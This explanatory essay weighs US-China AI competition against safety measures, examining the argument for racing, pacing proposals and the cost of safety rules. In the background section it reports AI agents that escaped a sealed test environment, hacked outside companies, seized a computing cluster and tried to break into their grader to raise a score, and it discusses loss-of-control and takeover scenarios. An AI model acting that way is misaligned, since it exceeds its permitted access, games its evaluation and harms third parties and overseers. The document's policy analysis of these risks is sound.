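# Competing with China on AI and investing in safety: when speed and caution conflict

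## Background: the two dangers and the state of the competition

The United States and China both treat artificial intelligence as a source of economic and military strength, and companies in the two countries are competing to build the most capable systems. Some people want those companies to slow down, because a rushed AI system might help somebody do great harm, or do harm on its own. Others want American companies to go as fast as they can, because a rival government might otherwise get powerful AI first. Many people have both worries, including Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that failing to build the technology would mean losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

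The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies can build one because it takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

### Harm from AI built in haste

The simpler part of this danger is misuse. A model that can find security holes in software will find them for a criminal as readily as for a defender, unless its developers have built and tested safeguards. Amodei (2026) makes this point about both cyberattacks and biological weapons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some of the relevant abilities already exist. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and pointed to models that can design working viral genomes and that beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Speed matters because a new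 ability can arrive before anyone has a defence against it.

The AI itself may misbehave. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing such goals. It could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

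On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that take actions on computers) had escaped a sealed test environment onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, as IFP recounts, and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

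The damage was small, and OpenAI's staff could still step in. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. So this was misalignment without lasting loss of control. Amodei worries about a repeat with stronger models. He estimates that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That is one executive's guess, but the failure it is based on is documented, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported milder incidents of the same kind.

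Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building the next AI systems, makes all of this more pressing because it can speed up progress. If models improve faster than the methods for monitoring them, each new model goes into use with weaker supervision than the last. And as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people see what is happening inside it. Some of this is already under way. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Amodei says a drastic acceleration across the industry began around the summer of 2026. IFP cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. It is much less clear how far the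 acceleration will go and how much danger it will bring.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, objects that such figures are subjective and that the percentage seems arbitrary, as may the period. That objection is fair, but it is no reason for comfort, because a low estimate would be just as subjective.

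### Harm from a rival getting there first

The opposite worry is about who holds the technology. The mildest version is that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and collect the economic gains. The most severe is that a government with much better AI than anyone else could break into other countries' networks, outclass their armies, or watch its own population more closely, and that the countries it threatened might have no time to catch up. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, as Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

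This danger need not come from China, though Americans usually describe it that way. Altman named loss of control and "too much concentration of power" as the two ways AI could go very badly. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) quotes his examples of the second, which were one country or one lab ending up with too much power. An American company could fit that description, and from Beijing's perspective the country to fear is the United States.

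China's goal is also in some doubt. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. By this account, they want AI in factories, hospitals, robots and government offices, and they see cheap, widely adopted models as a separate race. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about general intelligence, and the government could change its aims.

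### Who is competing, and with what

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also compete. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In April 2026 Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and American models have stayed ahead since.

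Money and chips account for much of the gap. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

The US government uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, to widen the gap. Rules from October 2022 and 2023 restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term but also pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips, which may leave it stronger later. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia, the American market leader, had at least 90% of that market before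 2023.

Chinese companies have stayed close anyway, partly through clever engineering and partly, it seems, through smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad. Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A company can collect these outputs by sending a rival's model huge numbers of questions through many accounts that hide who is asking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented such campaigns, and Anthropic attributes some of them to DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. Chan wants the campaigns stopped but doubts that they explain China's progress, because copying can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers publish real innovations.

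Many Chinese developers also release their models with open weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. This makes the model cheap to adopt, but it also means the developer can't recall it if somebody removes its safeguards. The best American models are mostly closed, and users pay for access.

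Both governments intervene in AI. Beijing sets national plans for it and finances chipmaking. Washington promotes its industry but has also blocked products. In June 2026 it blocked two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that officials had to use export control law because the country had no safety law written for AI.

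### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

The demand to slow down first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 people have signed it. They called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The signers wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors", but the body of the letter never mentions China. In today's debate, a pause means temporarily halting capability research while safety research continues.

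No general pause followed. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong; it would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His objection applies to only part of the letter, because the signers also wanted developers to draft shared safety rules and help governments build up regulators and auditors, which doesn't require a powerful model.

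President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and on 23 July the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares this to the space race. The introduction names no opponent, but later chapters propose countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening the chip controls. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the whole policy as a race with China.

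Most of the plan is about removing obstacles such as regulations, slow permits and power shortages. But it also concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It therefore recommends government research into how models work inside and how to keep them under control. So even the official case for speed includes some safety work.

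On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of the AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers at first, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers were a small minority of staff. By one rough count from the first day, they made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

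Their request was narrower than the one from 2023. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. They wanted the option to exist if the world needs it, but did not ask anyone to start pacing. They argued that the effort was needed because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as likely to be fatal, complained that the wording played down the threat. Other critics feared the proposal could lead to international tyranny. IFP objected that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, and noted that paced automated AI research might still bring much faster progress than today's.

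The quarrel reached the general public in September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published his essay, which proposed measures ranging from outside inspectors at his own company to coordination between governments. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the general idea within hours.

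President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins," and went on to call the executives' fears a hoax and to describe a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance granted that the risks were real but found it odd that so many companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like a Trojan horse. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected an attempt to hobble newer competitors. He added that any company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down without anyone's permission. That reply directly challenges the employees' letter, whose signers had said that competition makes it hard to slow down alone.

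Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst results, but asks why the company winning it should help set the pace. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. In November, Amodei published a second essay, on principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

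### The question in exact form

The debate over speed and safety is clearer when each safety measure is considered separately, though much of it treats the two as single things that a country has more or less of. One danger is that hurried AI causes a catastrophe somewhere in the world, through misuse or loss of control. The other is that a rival government gains dangerous power by developing AI first. A safety measure brings speed and caution into conflict only when it lowers the chance of the first and raises the chance of the second.

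To take some invented numbers, suppose a testing rule for American companies cuts H from 10% to 8%. If R stays at 5%, the rule may be expensive and frustrating, but it does not help the rival. If the delay raises R to 6%, the country has accepted one percentage point more risk from its rival in exchange for two points less risk from AI, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be. Chinese developers might adopt the same tests, or they might skip their own to try to catch up. Either response would change H, which includes the risk of agents escaping from Chinese labs as well as American ones.

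When do measures that reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control make it more likely that a rival gains power first, and how much more likely?

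## The argument for racing, premise by premise

President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is the shortest version of the case against slowing down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race on those terms is one that everybody could lose. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build powerful enough AI will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, or at least a very large advantage.
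2. China will press on whatever the United States does.
3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. Slowing down would lose the lead.

So the United States should not slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for all four premises in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Politicians of both parties have made shorter versions of the case, several of which law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything else. Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead but now rejects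 the argument's conclusion.

### A finish line or an ordinary competition

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology that he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as lopsided, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. The side in the lead might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

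Most technologies have not been races, as Scott Alexander points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten). Thomas Edison arguably won the race for electricity and got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford were early with cars, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much today.

A race has a finish line only if one side can get the technology while the others have nothing close to it. The race for nuclear weapons had one, because there is no slightly worse nuclear bomb that destroys half a city. Stealth bombers were different, because America's rivals still had planes, though these were easier to spot. Alexander argues that AI is like stealth bombers, because a country two years behind still has models, though worse ones.

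He makes an exception for AI that improves itself. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over the research and speeds up progress tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made another five years of progress at the old rate. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in what the two countries' models can do has grown from six months of ordinary progress to five years.

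By the same arithmetic, Aschenbrenner's argument needs a very large speed-up. To turn a six-month lead into a 20-to-30-year lead like the one in the Gulf War, automated research would have to go 40 to 60 times as fast as before. A two-year lead would need a speed-up of only 10 to 15 times. The argument also assumes that progress in weapons keeps up with progress in AI, which is a strong assumption because the weapons still have to be built.

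Alexander was sceptical of such a take-off when he wrote, before GPT-5 came out. The acceleration that Amodei describes since the summer of 2026 makes it harder to dismiss. But Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its gains kept compounding, whereas diminishing returns are normal in technology. They expect hardware, factories and electricity to become the limits. China is strong in at least electricity. By Aschenbrenner's own account, it built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If the leader hits a limit, the follower can catch up by reaching the same limit later.

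Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, contains the best reply. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. So the country with more chips should also improve its methods faster, especially once AI runs the experiments. This makes a lasting lead plausible, though it doesn't show that the lead would be decisive.

The argument for racing also assumes that better AI gives a country power over others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 may well dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it would dominate one at level 29, and a close rival will usually be at a nearby level. The rival can also catch up by stealing the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies at about two or three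 on a common five-level scale of computer security, where the top level keeps out the best-funded government hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious problem, which is why he wants the labs tightly secured.

Military superiority also doesn't guarantee political success. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures. Iraq offers evidence for both sides, because superior technology destroyed its army in 1991 but did not give Washington control over the country's politics in the later war. China is far stronger than Iraq ever was and has nuclear weapons, many of which, according to Arbel and Tokson, are not connected to any network that an AI could hack. Aschenbrenner answers that swarms of tiny drones could hunt the weapons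 down and that automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. That may be possible one day, but nobody has shown that a lead of a year or two would be enough to achieve it.

The milder form of the premise has much better support. Anthropic concedes that there is no finish line and describes an ongoing contest. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built the model first, the Chinese government could have been the first to use it to break into American systems. An advantage like that justifies some sacrifice, but not an unlimited one, and Arbel and Tokson conclude that policymakers should weigh its benefits against its drawbacks as they would for any other technology.

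Even the Trump administration is divided on the strong form. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks took winning to mean that the world would run on American chips and software, which is a competition for market share that nobody wins permanently.

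### Is China racing?

Chinese developers will almost certainly keep improving their models. The second premise is stronger, because it also requires that an American slowdown would not lead China to slow down. One test is whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

China's published plans don't suggest so, which fits Chan's testimony. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions general intelligence or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is also how Alexander sees it.

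Spending supports a similar conclusion. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious state project to build general intelligence would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are mostly missing so far.

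This evidence is limited, partly because much of it comes from one circle of researchers. The *Transformer* article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. A secret programme also wouldn't appear in public plans, although the data centres for a very large one would be hard to hide.

On the other side, Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its generals see AI as the way to catch up with and then overtake the American military. The Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that China is a determined military rival. But putting today's models into drones is still deployment, and a country can do a lot of it without trying to build a superintelligence.

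Safety practice in China is a stronger reason for concern. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an incentive to quote the figures, but the government ran the test. The test suggests that a Chinese lead would come with weaker safeguards, whether or not anyone in Beijing is aiming for superintelligence.

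China could also change course quickly. Aschenbrenner expects it to, so on his view it doesn't matter much that China isn't racing yet. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. He argues that as revenues rise and AI starts to do the work of engineers, Chinese leaders will see what falling behind would mean for them.

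Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that American policy could help change minds in Beijing. If Washington announces that it is racing for dominance, Beijing has reason to think it must do the same, and the prediction that China will race becomes self-fulfilling. A little evidence supports this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line about a race made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

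However, American success in AI can alarm Beijing as easily as American speeches can. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. If the United States slowed down, the speeches might stop giving China a reason to race, but China would still know what the best American models can do. China may well press on, but nobody knows whether it would do so regardless of American policy, because the United States has never tried slowing down.

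### What the lead would be for

The third premise seems the easiest to accept. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and to track people in Xinjiang, where it has held about a million Uyghurs in camps. Repression has always needed many people willing to carry it out, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that limit. Aschenbrenner goes further, imagining robotic police and soldiers who would never refuse an order, which would let a dictator rule without fear of a coup or an uprising. He argues that nobody knows for certain what the right values are, so people need to be able to discover their mistakes and change course, and a permanent dictatorship would end that. His case doesn't depend on American values being better.

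But Americans could use the same machinery. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give its controllers far more power than anyone else at home. Those controllers might be a single company, project leader or part of the security services, and in a race they would have built the system quickly, in secret and without public input. Amodei has a similar worry. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises, he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him and named AI companies, including by implication his own, as the next tier of risk.

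The two outcomes still differ, because the United States has elections, courts and a free press, which give it a better chance of restraining whoever holds the system. But those protections work only if nobody can ignore them. The more decisive the advantage in the first premise, the less they would restrain the holder, and the weaker the third premise becomes.

Alexander doubts the premise for a different reason. He asks why Xi Jinping would bother to put anybody in a camp if AI made everything abundant and its owner impossible to overthrow. He thinks most leaders, unless they were sadists, would let people enjoy themselves. This is too optimistic, because fear of revolt is only one reason rulers persecute people. Some do it because they think they know how everybody should live, and abundance wouldn't change that belief.

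It is also unclear what the United States would do with its lead. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly stop at "get ahead". Amodei and Aschenbrenner are partial exceptions. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly, keep the key chips from their rivals, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for supporting democracy. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer to leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted limits on dangerous AI.

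Rendall and colleagues argue that the second plan would work only if China did nothing while it lost, and then either gave in to threats or was weak enough for the United States to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The winner would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win such a contest permanently is to conquer the loser, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation, and that politicians who want that should say so in public.

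A more modest aim is to make sure that nobody else can dominate the United States. Bauschard, a critic of the race story, still says in *The Race to What?* (2026) that democracies need enough technical and military strength to deter an attack. Staying close to the front and having good defences may be enough for that. So even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, it doesn't follow that America needs an overwhelming lead of its own.

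### Racing now to slow down later

How much of its lead the United States would lose to a delay depends on the safety measure and on how quickly China can follow. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing, doesn't think the United States should always go as fast as it can. He expects that, in the middle of the most dangerous period, developers may need to stop for six months or put a large part of their compute into safety research. He wants a big lead so that America can "cash in" some of it for this purpose. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room to do so, but a two-month lead would not.

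His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about timing. Amodei thinks the moment for slowing down arrived in 2026. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it clearly hasn't, and that Trump's instinct about winning is right. The risk in waiting is that the moment never seems to come. A government that has spent years calling every delay a victory for China will find it hard to announce a six-month delay when the stakes are highest, especially if it can't be sure how far behind China is.

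### Can the premises defeat the conclusion?

Alexander accuses many people of holding two inconsistent views. They say that AI is just another technology, so we needn't worry about losing control of it, but also that America has to win the race, so it can't be careful. If AI is just another technology, coming second is no disaster. If AI can turn a small lead into total power overnight, its makers will have no time to check whether each new version still does what they want.

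That is a good reply to anyone who holds both views. It works less well against the middle position that AI research speeds up considerably but not explosively, a lead is valuable but not decisive, and the danger is serious but manageable. Anthropic's policy paper comes close to this position, as do many officials when they speak carefully.

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at the strong version. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They then derive three dangers from those assumptions:

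- **War.** If an American project could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. The first contradicts the case for racing, the second is unlikely for something so large, and the third means a close race with no time for safety.
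- **Loss of control.** A system that can beat the armies of great powers is also the worst possible system to lose control of. And it would probably gain a decisive advantage only by improving extremely fast, which is when control is hardest.
- **Power at home.** Whoever ran the system could overpower the democracy that it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman's own example shows that this doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards both results as equally bad, it should build. But the 10% leaves out war and the loss of democracy. If those have, say, a 7% and a 5% chance and are just as bad, the total risk from building is 22%, and Washington should hold back. The decision therefore depends on a few percentage points that nobody knows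 how to measure. Their firmer conclusion is that both countries would be better off if neither built it, so each has reason to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

The danger of war is also less certain than Rendall and colleagues suggest. They take it seriously partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so two countries might both expect to win. But they also note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless computing project. A calmer Chinese leadership makes war less likely, but it also makes it less likely that China is racing, which weakens the second premise. The other two risks they describe are simpler. The United States could lose the race, or both countries could lose control of what they build.

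Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the "triple risk" paper with a third author, focus on how racing affects safety work. Advocates of speed often say, with some justification, that safety researchers need the newest models, both to study and to help with the research. But if racing doubles the pace, researchers might get three months with each generation of models instead of six, and they would know less about each one before the next arrived. A test for dangerous abilities also loses most of its value if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. And several of the dangers call for laws or treaties, which better AI doesn't get passed or signed much faster.

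Their case has an important gap, which they admit. If a rival were certain to race regardless, most of the danger would exist anyway, and racing might add only a little to it while reducing the chance of defeat. They take no position on what a country should do in that case, because they don't believe any rival is certain to race. The argument for racing therefore depends largely on its second premise, and the evidence on that premise is about what a government would do in a situation it has never faced.

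### The argument as a lobbying tool

American companies have used the argument for almost a decade. In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies like facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.

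Later uses of the argument were more specific. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions for the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters also defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban never became law.

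Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three promises behind it. The first is a lasting lead. He argues that AI methods spread too fast for that, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, to which he replies that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is greater security. He expects deregulation to reduce security, because removing safeguards makes propaganda, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI easier to produce, and every country that deregulates to keep up adds to the danger for the rest.

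The third answer is the strongest, since a pandemic that began with a badly guarded American model would harm Americans too. The second is weaker because much of the research on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental regulation. The effects of a rule that pushed carmakers towards electric cars are weak evidence about the effects of a rule that makes an AI company wait three months. Abiri shows that deregulation can damage security, but some rules will still cause delays.

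People who agree that America is racing China can still disagree about which policy to choose. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America can win. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The government has at times agreed with Nvidia and allowed some advanced chips to go to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for decisive advantage.

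All of these people have something to gain. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essays. It invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The critics have interests too. Abiri teaches at Peking University, and *Transformer* gets most of its money from a foundation that also funded groups behind the Biden administration's chip controls. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

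People with an interest in a claim may still be right. Their interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, particularly when a company says the evidence is secret, and it helps explain why some claims are repeated so often. But each claim still has to be checked separately. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project looks doubtful regardless of what he asked for, because nine years later there is still no sign that Beijing has gathered the compute for one.

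## Which safety measures cost speed and which do not

The last premise of the argument for racing is that slowing down would lose the lead. Whether a safety measure slows a developer down depends on how much time, compute or performance the developer gives up to make a system safer. People in the field often call this sacrifice the safety tax, and it varies enormously between measures. Some measures require almost no sacrifice, and a few leave the country that adopts them better off in the competition.

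### Three kinds of measure

Some measures help with both safety and competition with China, and the clearest example is protecting a model's weights from theft. A spy who steals the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, so preventing theft preserves a lead. Good security also makes it harder for an AI system to break out of the data centre. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law.

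Work on reliability also helps both competitiveness and safety, because a model that invents facts is a worse product and a more dangerous one. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it reported that false claims on its own stress test had fallen to 8.3%, from 23.4% for the previous model, K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had a commercial reason to do this work even apart from safety.

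Other measures slow a developer only slightly. Outside testing, published safety plans and incident reports mostly take staff time and a little compute, and the developer can usually keep training in the meantime. For example, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports the early finding that K3 performed well below the newest frontier models. A test like this needs a few days with a finished model, and it causes a serious delay only if the developer has to wait for the result or act on it.

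The third kind of safety measure directly slows a developer down. A developer can move compute from capability research to safety research, delay a training run or a release, withhold a finished model, or abandon a line of research as too dangerous. OpenAI took several of these steps in August 2026, after its agents' escape and early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might be a critical cybersecurity risk. It paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It also devoted more compute to studying how its models reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had never paused any of its development over safety before.

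The boundaries between the three are rough, because how much a measure slows a company down can depend on when the company adopts it. OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen its defences and then attack them to look for weak points. Security helps with both aims in the long run, but this work took time away from training. OpenAI's new monitoring system, which watches the riskiest work, adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers.

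Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that was true, its earlier spending on safety had saved it time. But the claim also served Anthropic's interests while a competitor was in difficulty. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run of its own.

### Alexander's estimate

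In November 2025 Alexander tried to estimate how much the safety rules then under discussion would slow American AI. He looked at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, which all applied to the biggest developers and had broadly similar requirements. Companies would have to publish a safety policy and the rules their models are meant to follow, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if they could.

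His calculation has five steps:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. He puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. Big companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for one company to do the same work.
2. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. Even at the lower figure, $25 million adds only 0.1%.
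3. People who work at AI labs told him that the larger costs would be complexity, staff and delay. They suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1%.
4. Safety advocates would probably ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location. He allows another 1% for those.
5. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, American companies can afford a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times.

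Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. His percentages can be converted into time if equal multiples of compute are always worth the same amount of time. A doubling would then be worth about four to seven months, and smaller changes proportionately less.

| Added to the cost of training | American lead in compute | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (tests alone) | 9.99 times | 4 to 8 hours |
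| 1% (with staff and delay) | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% (with audits and chip location) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

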